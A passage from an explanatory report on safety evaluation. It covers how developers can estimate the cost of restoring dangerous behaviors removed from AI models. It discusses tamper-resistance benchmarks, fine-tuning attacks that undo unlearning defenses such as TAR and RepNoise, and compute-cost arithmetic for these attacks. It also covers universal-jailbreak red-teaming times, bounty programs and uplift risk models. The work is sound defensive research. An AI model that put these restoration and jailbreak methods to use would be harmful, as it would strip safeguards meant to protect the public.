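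Replacement cost also falls quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. If the trend continued, a model that costs $90 million to train today would cost about $30 million in a year and $10 million in two, assuming chip prices stayed the same. A new open-weight release could lower replacement cost in a single day.

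The attacker budget could also rise. In the forum discussion, one of the researchers imagined a future in which governments could trace large training runs. An attacker would then struggle to train a replacement unnoticed, and a defense that made restoration nearly as expensive as training from scratch would be "quite valuable".

Every developer can use this ceiling as an excuse for weak safeguards. If ten companies each publish a model whose removed behavior costs $50 to restore, each can truthfully say that stronger safeguards on its own model would protect nobody, because the other nine are available. None of them has a reason to improve, so the behavior stays cheap to restore for everyone.

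OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to limit how far they can use other developers' models to justify the risks of their own. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic commits to acknowledging when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on that comparison, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

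A fixed baseline is another protection. OpenAI asks how much a model would help a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon compared with the tools available in 2021. For new kinds of weapons, Anthropic gives the example of comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A rival's careless release in 2026 can't change either baseline. But an old baseline doesn't describe what an attacker can get today, so a developer needs the old one to judge how dangerous AI has made the world and a current one to judge what its own model adds.

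Evaluators estimating replacement cost should test the alternative models as hard as the developer's own. Wallace and colleagues gave extra weight to the comparison with existing models because OpenAI can do little about an open-weight model after releasing it. But they did not fine-tune the rival models to be dangerous, which they acknowledged led them to underestimate those models. This error is at least cautious, because it makes replacement cost look too high and the new model look riskier than it is.

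### Attackers' resources in company policies

Anthropic's policy, in the version that took effect in July 2026, describes attackers more clearly than the other company's policy. It recommends industry-wide protections for each dangerous capability, and it assumes stronger attackers for stronger capabilities. For models that could help make known types of chemical or biological weapons, a developer should argue that "individual users and relatively small teams" won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For models that could help design new types, the protections should hold against "even well-resourced and -staffed threat actors", including people with stolen or modified weights.

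A footnote describes an example of a well-resourced team as "a program with millions of dollars available" and support from recent PhDs from leading universities. This is close to OpenAI's team with a seven-figure computing budget, although Anthropic's sum seems to cover the whole program, not just computing. Anthropic does not commit to testing against that sum. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) describes an earlier weapons threshold, added in 2025, that concerned "moderately resourced state programs", but gives no amount.

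The policy also says Anthropic expects that protecting the weights of models that could help design new weapons would require security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". SL4 is the fourth of five security levels, which RAND matched to its five attacker classes, so it implies an attacker budget of 100 people, $10 million and a year. Anthropic adds that the right level depends on the strongest plausible attackers outside any credible safety regime. For AI that could automate whole fields of research, it extends the recommendation to cover users backed by top-tier states and insiders as senior as its chief executive.

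These are recommendations to the industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them unilaterally. For the new-weapons threshold, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 protections to more kinds of use. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about the 2026 rewrite, describes the ASL-3 rules for deployed models as primarily about attackers with "relatively modest resources and expertise". The attacker in the recommendation is therefore much stronger than the one those protections were mainly designed to stop.

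In earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic set 1% of compute as the effort testers should put into drawing out a model's dangerous capabilities. In October 2024 the company replaced this with a general requirement to "match expected efforts of potential adversaries", explaining that specific methods can become outdated. This is a fair reason not to fix a testing method in a policy, but a weaker reason to have no budget, since a company can revise a number every year, and outsiders can't check whether testers matched the expected efforts if nobody has stated them.

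OpenAI's framework doesn't specify an attacker budget, meaning how many resources an attacker would have. Its tests should approximate "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors", where elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. OpenAI does adjust this for access. For example, testers should fine-tune the model if the company plans to release the weights. The framework also lists "success per resources", which is close to restoration cost, as a possible measure of how well safeguards withstand attack. It is more exact about harm than about attackers' resources, and counts harm as severe at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

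A critic in the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" against misuse. Specifying an attacker budget would partly answer that complaint. Wallace and colleagues gave one for gpt-oss, but in a research paper about that single release, and the framework does not require one for later releases.

OpenAI may yet add an attacker budget to its safety framework. In August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the framework's thresholds to classify the company's Astra model.

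### An illustrative set of budgets

The table below applies this reasoning to one behavior, detailed help with making a known biological weapon. The figures are illustrative, and a developer would need to justify its own. The table lists the novice first because biology experts already know much of what the model could tell them. The open-weights team needs machine learning experts who could restore the behavior for other people to use. In every row, replacement cost limits how much resistance is worth building.

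| Access level | Plausible adversary | Illustrative budget | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | A lone novice | $30,000 and three months | Almost anyone can open an account. The money is the upper limit that Clymer and colleagues use, and the time is well above their two-week minimum |
| Hosted fine-tuning | A small group with one machine-learning engineer and a convincing business as cover | $100,000 and six months | The provider's checks put off most lone amateurs. The sum is a judgment between RAND's OC2 and OC3 |
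| Open weights | A skilled team willing to publish the restored model | $5 million of computing, ten specialists and one year | The sum is near the middle of the seven-figure range that Wallace and colleagues assumed. One success would serve everyone who downloads the result |
| Weights stolen from the developer | A state-sponsored group whose copy might leak or be sold | $10 million, 100 people and one year | This is RAND's OC4. The budget leaves out the cost of theft because a later holder of the file might not have paid it |
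| Weights, published or stolen | A major state with its own AI laboratory | No useful budget | The state could train its own model, so the developer should estimate how much the release would save it |

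## Measuring what restoration costs

A developer that has set an attacker budget still needs a restoration cost to compare it with. Testers measure this cost by trying to restore the behavior themselves and recording what they spend. The result depends heavily on choices they make before training starts, because a slightly different definition of success, or one more kind of attack, can make the measured cost much lower.

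### Deciding what counts as restored

Testers first need a score and a level at which the behavior counts as restored. In the phishing example, the level was a usable email in nine attempts out of ten. For dangerous knowledge, researchers often use the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice exam on subjects that could help someone make weapons. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25%.

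A score of 25%, the guessing level on four-choice questions, doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Qi and colleagues tested a model trained with TAR, a 2024 method meant to make unlearning hard to undo. Under the standard procedure, which compares how likely the model is to output each of the four answer letters, it scored at about the guessing level. When they put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read the answers from its full replies, it scored above 45% with the same weights. Part of the removed knowledge therefore took almost no effort to restore. TAR's developers later released a version without this weakness.

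Testers should also keep the exam questions out of the training text, since a model can memorize answers. When Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned an unfiltered model on exam questions, it got 68.9% of those questions right but only 60.0% of the ones they had held back. The held-out score better measures what the model can do for an attacker.

Written answers need a different kind of score. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a set of standard tests for open-weight models, uses StrongREJECT, a scale from 0 to 1 that combines whether the model complies with a harmful request and how specific and convincing its answer is. A low score after an attack can reflect poor answers rather than resistance. The smallest models tested scored lower than the larger ones, but one small model refused about as rarely as a much larger one from the same family and scored lower mainly because its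 answers were worse.

A developer can reasonably count a behavior as restored once the model scores as high on it as it did before the removal. If the developer filtered the pretraining data instead, the baseline is the score of an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. If the behavior would already be dangerous at half the baseline, the developer should use that lower score as the threshold.

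### Requiring that the model stay useful

Training that removes a model's refusals can also make it much less capable. When Hossain and colleagues picked the attack that made the model Qwen3-8B look most harmful, its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad academic exam, fell from 59% to 18%. The model complied with harmful requests but was probably too incompetent to help anyone. The researchers therefore counted an attack only if it lowered the exam score by no more than a tenth of its starting value, which for Qwen3-8B means a score of at least about 53%.

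This condition can be too strict for some attackers. A fraudster doesn't need a model that can do physics, so testers who discard every restored model that has lost that ability will overstate the cost of restoring phishing. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that a successful attack may not always need to meet the condition. They also found that drops in MMLU-Pro scores were unrelated to changes on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills. So for a biological behavior, a general exam is a poor check of whether the restored model is useful. Testing the skills the attacker needs would be better, with a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task where possible.

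Testers should also measure how useful the model was before the attack, because a developer can make any behavior hard to restore by ruining the model. The corrected TAR model was nearly ruined. Qi and colleagues found that it solved 4.8% of a set of grade-school math problems, compared with 74.4% for the original model, and that it often answered questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense.

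### Fixing the attacks and recording the cheapest success

Restoration cost is a minimum, so testers have to say which attacks they took the minimum over. Rosati and colleagues give a formal version for fine-tuning. An attack $\mathcal{A}$ specifies which weights the attacker trains, by what method and with what settings. Let $\theta$ be the released weights, $\theta_t$ the weights after $t$ training steps, and $\mathcal{L}$ the model's error, or loss, on the target data. Recovery time is the first step at which the expected loss is no higher than a chosen level $\epsilon$:

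$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta;\mathcal{A}) = \min\{\,t : \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)] \le \epsilon\,\}$$

If the loss never gets that low, recovery time is infinite. A robust claim concerns a whole family of attacks $\mathfrak{A}$, so it uses the fastest one:

$$\tau^{\epsilon}_{\mathfrak{A}}(\theta) = \min_{\mathcal{A}\in\mathfrak{A}}\ \tau^{\epsilon}(\theta;\mathcal{A})$$

The first crossing is the right one to record even if the model later gets worse again, because an attacker can stop there.

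The formula counts only training steps, so anything the attacker does to the model beforehand has to be counted separately. In one test on a very small model that had unlearned two news topics, preparation that took little compute and left the model's outputs unchanged cut recovery from 280 steps to 25. That was a single pair of runs, but Rosati and colleagues saw the same kind of effect in their rescaling experiment on filtered models.

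The family should include everything the assumed attacker could plausibly try, as well as the harmless fine-tuning that ordinary customers do. A long list of attacks can still lack variety. TAR's developers tested it against 28 "adversaries" and reported the average result. Qi and colleagues pointed out that in the biology tests 20 of the 28 were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same data with different settings. The kind of attack that worked best accounted for only two of the 28, so the average hid its success, even though a real attacker would choose that kind.

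The same attack can give very different results from run to run. In 2024, Qi and colleagues repeated the published tests of TAR and of RepNoise, an earlier defense by Rosati and colleagues, using only the kinds of attack that each defense claimed to resist. The published RepNoise tests had no randomness. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the training examples and ran each test five times, the most harmful result at two of the three training settings almost matched that of the undefended model. The TAR paper had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and the third partly succeeded, with an exam score of about 45%. When each attack was run five times, all three produced a score above 60% at least once, close to that of the original model.

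The published numbers were within the range of the new runs, so the original researchers had run too few tests rather than misreported their results. The attacks succeeded even more reliably with a more widely used training program or slightly different settings. These results cover only two defenses from 2024, on models with seven or eight billion weights, but they're a strong reason to distrust any restoration cost that comes from a single run.

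The formal definition of recovery time has a gap. It uses the expected loss, which averages over the randomness in an attack, but an attacker can run the attack five times and keep the best model. Testers should do the same and include all five runs in the restoration cost.

### Why zero information is no guarantee

A developer would save a lot of work if a measurement of the finished model could show that restoration must be slow. The obvious candidate is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing helps predict another. If the mutual information between a model's internal activity and the right answer is zero, knowing the activity doesn't help at all in guessing the answer.

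But Rosati and colleagues' one-weight counterexample, described earlier, has zero mutual information and still recovers in one training step. Zero mutual information alone therefore can't guarantee that recovery takes more than one step, because any such guarantee would have to hold for this model too.

A variation with two weights shows that two releases can both output zero and contain no information about the answer, yet differ greatly in how easily training restores them. Suppose the model outputs $abx$, where $x$ is the input and the right answer is again $x$. If the developer releases it with $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, one training step restores it. If both weights are zero, changing either one alone leaves the output at zero, so the gradient is zero and ordinary training never restores the model. Someone who holds the weights could still set them by hand.

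The researchers saw the same pattern in a less artificial experiment. They attached a small trainable component to a language model so that it could sort news articles by topic, and prepared 14 versions that gave identical outputs and contained no information about the topics. With the training settings held fixed, some versions typically recovered in one step, another took about 306, and six had not recovered after 500. Five of those six seemed resistant only because one setting didn't suit them. If the attacker had adjusted it, they would have followed exactly the same path as the reference version, which typically took one step.

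None of this shows that unlearning or data filtering is useless. Either may slow an attack in practice, and Rosati and colleagues say so.

### Upper bounds and lower bounds

Suppose the cheapest successful restoration that testers found cost $5,000. Somebody could repeat their method, so restoration costs at most $5,000, but somebody else might find a way to do it for $50. Testing therefore gives an upper bound on restoration cost. A claim of removal needs a lower bound, since it says that restoration costs more than the attacker budget times the margin.

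With $C$ for the true restoration cost, $C_{\text{found}}$ for the cheapest success found, $B$ for the budget and $m$ for the margin, the tests establish the inequality on the left while the claim needs the one on the right:

$$C \le C_{\text{found}} \qquad\qquad C > mB$$

If $C_{\text{found}}$ is no more than $mB$, the claim is false. If it is higher, the tests have neither refuted nor proved the claim. In the phishing example, the "removed" verdict for people who could only send prompts meant only that the testers had found nothing cheaper than $20,000.

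For the same reason, an attack that fails after 500 steps should be recorded as "more than 500 steps for this attack", not as 500 or "never". Statisticians call such a result censored. Rosati and colleagues recorded their failed attacks this way.

A mathematical proof could in principle supply the lower bound, but they don't have one. Their analysis of realistic training calculates how many steps are enough for an attack to succeed, which is another upper bound. A proof of resistance would have to limit how much progress any allowed attack could make at every point in training, and a measurement taken at release can't establish that limit if the model's internal features change as it trains.

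Developers can instead offer evidence about the search for cheaper attacks. A restoration cost of $5,000 is more believable if several independent teams looked for something cheaper, and if the lowest figure stopped falling long before they gave up. The search in TamperBench did not fully meet this standard. In a side experiment with 70 trials for each version of an attack, a larger training set raised the best harmfulness score from about 0.63 to about 0.7. The margin $m$ has to cover whatever the search missed, so a developer that searched briefly needs a larger margin.

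Although the true cost is unknown, its order across access levels is not. Each deeper level adds options without taking any away, and the minimum over a longer list can't be higher than the minimum over a shorter one:

$$C_{\text{weights}} \le C_{\text{hosted fine-tuning}} \le C_{\text{prompts}}$$

This excludes the price of getting access and assumes that running the model privately costs no more than using the service. The hardware for a large model could be expensive, but someone with published weights can still use the developer's service if there is one.

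The ordering is a useful check on test results. If testers report $1,500 for hosted fine-tuning and $4,000 for open weights, they have searched too little in the open-weights case, not shown that publishing the weights makes the model safer. They should lower the $4,000 to at most $1,500, plus any extra hardware. The true cost may be much lower, because someone training a private copy doesn't have to get past a provider's checks.

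### How two benchmarks score resistance

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, most with eight billion weights or fewer, against nine kinds of tampering. For nearly every pairing of model and attack, they ran 40 trials with different settings and kept the most harmful result that passed their usefulness condition. The worst attack on every model produced a harmfulness score above 0.74. Five of the models had extra defenses. Of these defenses, TAR lowered the worst score the most, by 0.12, but the TAR model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model.

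A smaller experiment in the same paper is better evidence for judging removal against a budget. The researchers weakened one attack by limiting it to 64 training steps and making nearly all of its training data harmless, then tuned a defense called Booster against it. On Qwen3-8B, Booster cut the harmfulness score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every defended model they tried scored at least 0.82. A developer could truthfully report either result, and a reader who didn't know the strength of the attack couldn't reconcile them.

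The benchmark measures how harmful a model becomes for a roughly fixed effort, not the restoration cost. But its trials range from 16 to 1,024 steps, so the researchers could measure that cost with the same experiments by choosing a harmfulness level in advance and reporting the shortest trial that reached it.

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, follow the model through the attack instead of looking only at the end. They point out that a model which holds out for 400 steps and then collapses is more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both finish in the same state. They fine-tuned eleven models for 500 steps and tested them every 100. Safety $S$ is the share of WMDP biology questions that the model gets wrong, and capability $K$ is its average score on three general tests. The tamper resistance integral adds up their product over the run:

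$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T S(t)\,K(t)\,dt$$

The reported scores are all below 0.4, so in effect they are averages over the run. Multiplying the two quantities prevents a broken model from getting a high score for safety alone. The TAR model had the lowest score, reported as 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the text. It answered only about 8% of biology questions correctly on average, much worse than guessing, probably because it often failed to give a usable answer.

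The other rankings are less informative. Dahlgren and Muhamed report that a Llama 3 model with a defense called latent adversarial training outperformed the undefended model, scoring 0.321 to its 0.316. But changing the number of examples in each training step moved the undefended model's score by 0.022, more than four times the gap between the two models. The undefended model was also a slightly newer version, Llama 3.1, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the defense.

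The integral also doesn't show how many steps an attacker would need to budget for. A capable model that never had anything removed can get the same score as a weaker one with a durable safeguard, and the top two models had no special defense. The curve of biology scores over the 500 steps would be more useful, because a reader could see when, if ever, the model crossed a dangerous level.

### Converting steps to dollars

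Researchers usually report resistance in training steps, but a step has no fixed size. Each step in the tests of filtered models by Rosati and colleagues covered four exam questions. In TamperTest, each step could cover more than 16,000 tokens. The cost depends on the total amount of text and the size of the model, and a common rule of thumb gives the computing required:

$$\text{operations} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

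For each parameter and token, the computer does about two operations to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights.

The longest attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran on their filtered models took 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. With 6.9 billion parameters, the formula gives

$$6 \times (6.9\times10^{9}) \times (3\times10^{8}) \approx 1.2\times10^{19}\ \text{operations}$$

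An H100, an Nvidia data center chip, can do roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second at the precision common in training. Training runs leave much of that capacity unused. At 40% utilization, the attack takes about 31,000 seconds, or just under nine hours. At an assumed rental price of $2.30 an hour, it costs about $20, and at $4 an hour, about $35. Rental prices change, so testers should use a current quote and report it.

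A model that "resisted 10,000 steps" therefore withstood an attack that used about $20 of computing. It is still much more resistant than a model that fails after a few hundred steps, but an amateur in RAND's lowest class, with $1,000, could afford to run the $20 attack 50 times. By the same arithmetic, each 500-step attack in TamperTest would cost less than a dollar on a model with eight billion parameters, so the benchmark provides little evidence of how well a model would resist an attacker who has even $100.

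The same formula gives the cost of training from scratch, which is an upper limit on restoration cost. Pretraining a model of this size on 550 billion tokens would take about 16,000 hours on one H100, or roughly $36,000 at the assumed price. Both this cost and the $20 for fine-tuning grow in proportion to the number of parameters. A model 100 times larger would cost about $2,000 to fine-tune on the same text, and would need many chips at once to fit in memory.

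### Adding data, labor and failed runs

The $20 covers one run by somebody who already has the right training text and knows which settings to use. It leaves out failed runs, the cost of finding and checking the text, the wages of everyone involved, and the tests for whether the behavior has come back. The table below fills in these items with invented quantities for a model with 6.9 billion parameters.

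| Item | Invented quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Successful run | Nine hours on one H100 | $20 |
| Failed runs | 39 runs of the same length | $780 |
| Finding and checking the training text | 40 hours of a subject expert at $75 an hour | $3,000 |
| Running the training and testing the results | 60 hours of an engineer at $100 an hour | $6,000 |
| Total | | $9,800 |

Computing accounts for only 8% of this total, so a developer that reported it alone would make restoration look about twelve times cheaper than it is. However, the data can cost much less than the table shows. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples restored much of the harmful question-answering that RepNoise was supposed to prevent. When harmless examples are enough, the attacker doesn't need a subject expert to gather dangerous text.

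The total also depends on whether another team has already restored the behavior. Someone who obtained the first team's text and settings might need only one run and three hours of an engineer's time, costing $320 in total. On RAND's scale, the original restoration is just within the $10,000 limit for a professional attacker, and the repeat is well within the $1,000 limit for an amateur. Testers should report both figures, because the lower one becomes the relevant restoration cost as soon as the text and settings are public.

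The results should list hours and skills separately from the dollar total, so that readers can work out the price for attackers with different skills. At the prompts-only level, there is no training run to price, so hours of skilled effort become the main measure.

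## Setting the threshold for users who can only send prompts

When users can only send prompts, a claim that a behavior has been removed applies to the developer's whole service, not just the model.

Clymer and colleagues wrote their example as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Their hypothetical developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests. It also runs classifiers, separate AI systems that screen each request before the model answers and each answer before the user sees it. It checks customers' identities, bans accounts that keep sending suspicious requests, and pays people who report jailbreaks. Every 24 hours it retrains the model and the classifiers on the jailbreaks it has found. Anthropic's published plan for its ASL-3 protections includes similar measures, such as classifiers, access controls, a bounty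 program and rapid response.

Each of these measures adds to restoration cost. Classifiers make an attacker spend time looking for a request that gets through. A ban takes away the attacker's account, and identity checks make the next one harder to open. Patching can force the attacker to start again, because a jailbreak that worked one day may fail the next. If the developer later drops the identity checks, the earlier measurement of restoration cost no longer applies, even though the model is the same.

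### Measuring the delay

Clymer and colleagues measure restoration cost mainly in time, for a novice with less than $30,000. Experts on the threat first write harmful requests that represent what such a novice would need to ask. If they leave out important requests, the rest of the test measures the wrong thing. A red team, paid to attack the system, then tries to get answers to these requests, in any order and with any wording. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer).

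Each tester's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent. If a tester finds a universal jailbreak, which works on nearly any harmful request, the curve will stay flat for a long time and then climb steeply. That climb could be misleading, because the tester can work through the whole list in an afternoon, whereas a real novice would use only a few answers a day and might find the jailbreak patched overnight. The hypothetical developer therefore patches jailbreaks during the test after every three fulfilled requests, or after 24 hours if that comes sooner. It chose three because its experts judged that a novice couldn't benefit from more in a day.

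Bans need a separate test because testers who kept getting banned would spend their time opening accounts instead of looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their total. To work out how much time to add, it has a second red team try to get past the identity checks. Criminals could use some methods that testers legally can't, so experts estimate how much those would help and adjust the result.

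Testers also need a reason to succeed. An employee who owns shares may not want to delay a launch, so Clymer and colleagues recommend contractors who have no stake in the company and earn a wage plus a bonus for getting past the safeguards. Participants in a public bounty get paid only if they succeed. Both groups should have at least the resources of a novice, including cash to buy jailbreaks. The contractors are also better at getting past safeguards than most novices, so they should take less time, which makes the estimate of restoration cost err on the low side.

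### Turning delay into risk

A delay of 40 days prevents harm only if people give up before the 40 days are over. Clymer and colleagues estimate how many would do so with what they call an uplift model, where uplift is the risk that the assistant adds to the risk that already exists. Its central equation is

$$p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{pre}}(r/Q)$$

Here $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ is the probability that an attempt to cause the harm succeeds if the person spends time $t$ on it with the unguarded assistant's help, and $p_{\text{post}}(t)$ is the same probability with the safeguards on. The person has had $r$ harmful requests answered. With the unguarded assistant they make $Q$ such requests per day, so $r$ requests would take $r/Q$ days. $E(r)$ is the total extra time needed to evade the safeguards for all $r$ requests, and it is a random variable because some people are luckier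 or more skilled than others.

In the equation, safeguards only delay an attacker. Someone who gets 50 answers from a guarded model takes longer than someone who gets the same 50 from an unguarded one, but is equally likely to succeed.

The yearly risk with safeguards is then

$$R_{\text{post}} = aD\int_0^\infty p_{\text{post}}(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

where $a$ is the expected number of attempts a year, $D$ is the expected damage from each success, and $f(t)$ is the probability density of the time that people put into an attempt. Replacing $p_{\text{post}}$ with $p_{\text{none}}$, the probability of success with no assistant at all, gives the existing risk $R_{\text{none}}$. The uplift is $R_{\text{post}} - R_{\text{none}}$.

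The paper's printed formula for $R_{\text{none}}$ has $p_{\text{pre}}$ where, under its definitions, it should have $p_{\text{none}}$. Anyone who copies the formula should correct this, because the printed version would make the uplift calculation subtract the unguarded risk. Safeguards in this model can only slow people down, so the calculated uplift would be zero or less for every assistant, however dangerous.

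### A worked example

In this invented example, a harmful project requires answers to 100 requests and an attacker makes five a day, so an assistant without safeguards would supply all the answers in 20 days. The safeguards add 40 days. Ten people a year attempt the project, and each has no chance of success until they have all the answers and a 2% chance after that.

| | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
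|---|---|---|
| Days needed to get all 100 answers | 20 | 60 |
| Share of attempters who last that long | 50% | 10% |
| Attempts a year that get that far | 5 | 1 |
| Expected successes a year | 0.1 | 0.02 |

The safeguards reduce the expected rate from one success every 10 years to one every 50. If the same people would achieve 0.005 successes a year with no assistant, the guarded assistant adds 0.015 a year. With an average of 1,000 deaths per success, it adds 15 expected deaths a year, compared with 95 for the unguarded assistant. The developer has to decide in advance whether it can accept 15 additional expected deaths a year.

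A developer can also work backwards to the restoration cost it needs. If it could accept only 0.01 successes a year in total, no more than 5% of attempters could finish. It would have to estimate how long it takes for 95% of attempters to give up, then use safeguards to make the project last at least that long. If that took 80 days, the threshold for prompts-only access would be 60 days of added delay, since the project takes 20 days anyway.

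This approach and a single attacker budget can give different results. The illustrative budget for a lone novice seeking a biological weapon was $30,000 and three months. The 60 days in the table fall within that budget, so the behavior would not count as removed for that person, even though the safeguards prevent four-fifths of the expected successes. Both results are correct, because the budget test measures whether the safeguards would stop a particular determined person, while the uplift model also counts everyone who would give up sooner. For a catastrophic harm, a developer should report both.

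### What red teams have measured

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives the clearest figures for real services. The institute, a government body that tests AI models, recorded how long its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes and the second more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. The institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

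Seven hours is about one working day, far short of the 40 days in the example. Once an expert has found a universal jailbreak, other requests also take little extra effort unless a patch or a ban interrupts the work. So if safeguards like these did add 40 days for a novice, most of the delay would have to come from the novice's lack of skill and from bans and patches. The institute expects a novice to take far longer than its experts but doesn't give a figure.

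The time needed to find a jailbreak also depends on the subject of the request. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's testing, gives a time of about five hours for biological misuse requests on one model. The institute's report says that jailbreaks for other kinds of harmful request are often much easier to find, because companies have defended most heavily against biological misuse. A developer with a good result for biology therefore can't use it to claim that jailbreaks for phishing take a long time to find.

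Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack its classifiers several times. In an early bounty program, it counted 183 active participants, who spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months. VentureBeat reported that the reward was $15,000 and that none of them succeeded. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that an eight-day public challenge in February 2025 attracted 339 participants and that Anthropic paid a total of $55,000 to four teams, including one with a universal jailbreak.

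Later versions have held up better. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports more than 1,700 hours of attacks that found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that an outside bounty had run for over 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, but that the UK institute had made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

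In the early program, 183 people spent 3,000 hours in total, or about 16 hours each on average. The two-week minimum that Clymer and colleagues set for a misuse attempt is about 80 hours of full-time work. Some participants surely did far more than the average, but most of the program's effort probably went into attempts much shorter than the ones a developer should worry about. The results do show that many people tried different ideas, which is useful evidence because anyone can use a jailbreak that one person finds.

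Payouts are harder to interpret than hours. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that works on a set of biological questions, compared with up to $25,000 in Anthropic's program for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Someone who finds a jailbreak would earn more from a $35,000 bounty than from selling it to one novice with under $30,000, but could earn $50,000 by selling it to ten novices for $5,000 each. A payout is the price a finder accepted for a jailbreak. Finding it may have cost much less, and a novice's share of the price could be lower still.

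### Reacting after launch

Before launch, usually a few hundred people at most have attacked the safeguards. Afterwards, anyone with an account can try, and a single user can publish a universal jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues therefore describe a hypothetical developer that keeps its red team working for as long as the service runs and lets it search the internet and buy what is for sale. If an evaluation predicts that the risk will exceed the developer's threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. One month is an arbitrary placeholder for however long a real developer would need.

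To see whether responding within a month is fast enough, they simulated a worst case in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. Attackers keep their progress on unfinished projects and continue at the pace possible without safeguards. The risk rises quickly but not instantly, because each project still takes time. With the paper's example figures, the risk crossed the threshold three months after the jailbreak appeared, so a developer that responded within a month would have had two months to spare.

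The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people make an attempt. That seems optimistic, since news of a working jailbreak could attract people who wouldn't otherwise try. The three months also depend on how long the harmful project takes. In the 100-request example, someone who started on the day the jailbreak appeared could have all the answers in 20 days, before the month was over. A month of exposure would still add only about 0.01 expected successes, but the developer couldn't claim to stop every attempt in time.

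Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On June 12 the US government placed the model under export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of its safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. The model returned on July 1 with a new classifier that, by the company's account, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often. The model returned 19 days after the export controls were imposed, which is within the one-month rule, although a government order took it offline.

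Anthropic maintained that the bypass had exposed little. In its tests, several weaker models, including some from other companies, could identify the same software vulnerabilities. Restoring that behavior in Fable 5 evidently took little effort, but so did getting it from other models.

Anthropic later published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks that combines these two considerations. Two of its four scores concern the attacker's effort: how hard the technique is to obtain, and how much work it takes to turn it into an attack. The other two concern what the attacker gains, measured by how many kinds of task the jailbreak works on and how far it goes beyond existing tools. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest grade regardless of its other scores. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that leads a model to find the software flaw Log4Shell. It would have been serious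 in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but it would get the lowest grade today because every scanner detects it.

A scale like this could help a developer decide which jailbreaks to fix within hours and which can wait. The draft partly guards against lenient grading by letting the developer raise the calculated grade but never lower it, although that rule doesn't help if the four scores themselves are too low.

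### Where the uplift model fails

Clymer and colleagues say that their argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests. In the example, the safeguards add 40 days to 100 requests, or 0.4 days per request. A project that needed only five requests would take one day without safeguards and three days with them. Hardly anybody willing to spend one day on a serious crime would give up because it took three. The developer would also have almost no time to notice the attempt, ban the account or patch the jailbreak. For such a harm, the developer needs safeguards that nearly always work the first time, or has to withhold the ability from the public.

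An attacker may also need fewer requests than the developer expects. In the model, people facing safeguards ask the same questions in the same order as people without them. In practice, someone who struggles to get answers past the safeguards will probably look elsewhere for the ones that are easy to find. If only 30 of the 100 requests were hard to answer from other sources, the safeguards would add 12 days instead of 40.

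The other weakness is that experts have to guess most of the numbers, including the number of attempts and the attackers' persistence. The red team measures $E(r)$, and tests of the unguarded model give some information about $p_{\text{pre}}$. If 30% of attempters in the example, rather than 10%, lasted 60 days, expected successes would be 0.06 a year and the safeguards would prevent only two-fifths of the harm. If persistence stayed at 10% but there were 50 attempts a year instead of 10, the guarded assistant would produce as many successes as the table gives for the unguarded one.

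Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and suggest choosing cautious values. They also warn that too much caution would raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. A developer can partly address this problem by publishing results for a range of values and stating which guess would have to be wrong for the verdict to change. The model is more reliable for comparing two sets of safeguards on the same service, because both estimates then use the same guesses about attackers.

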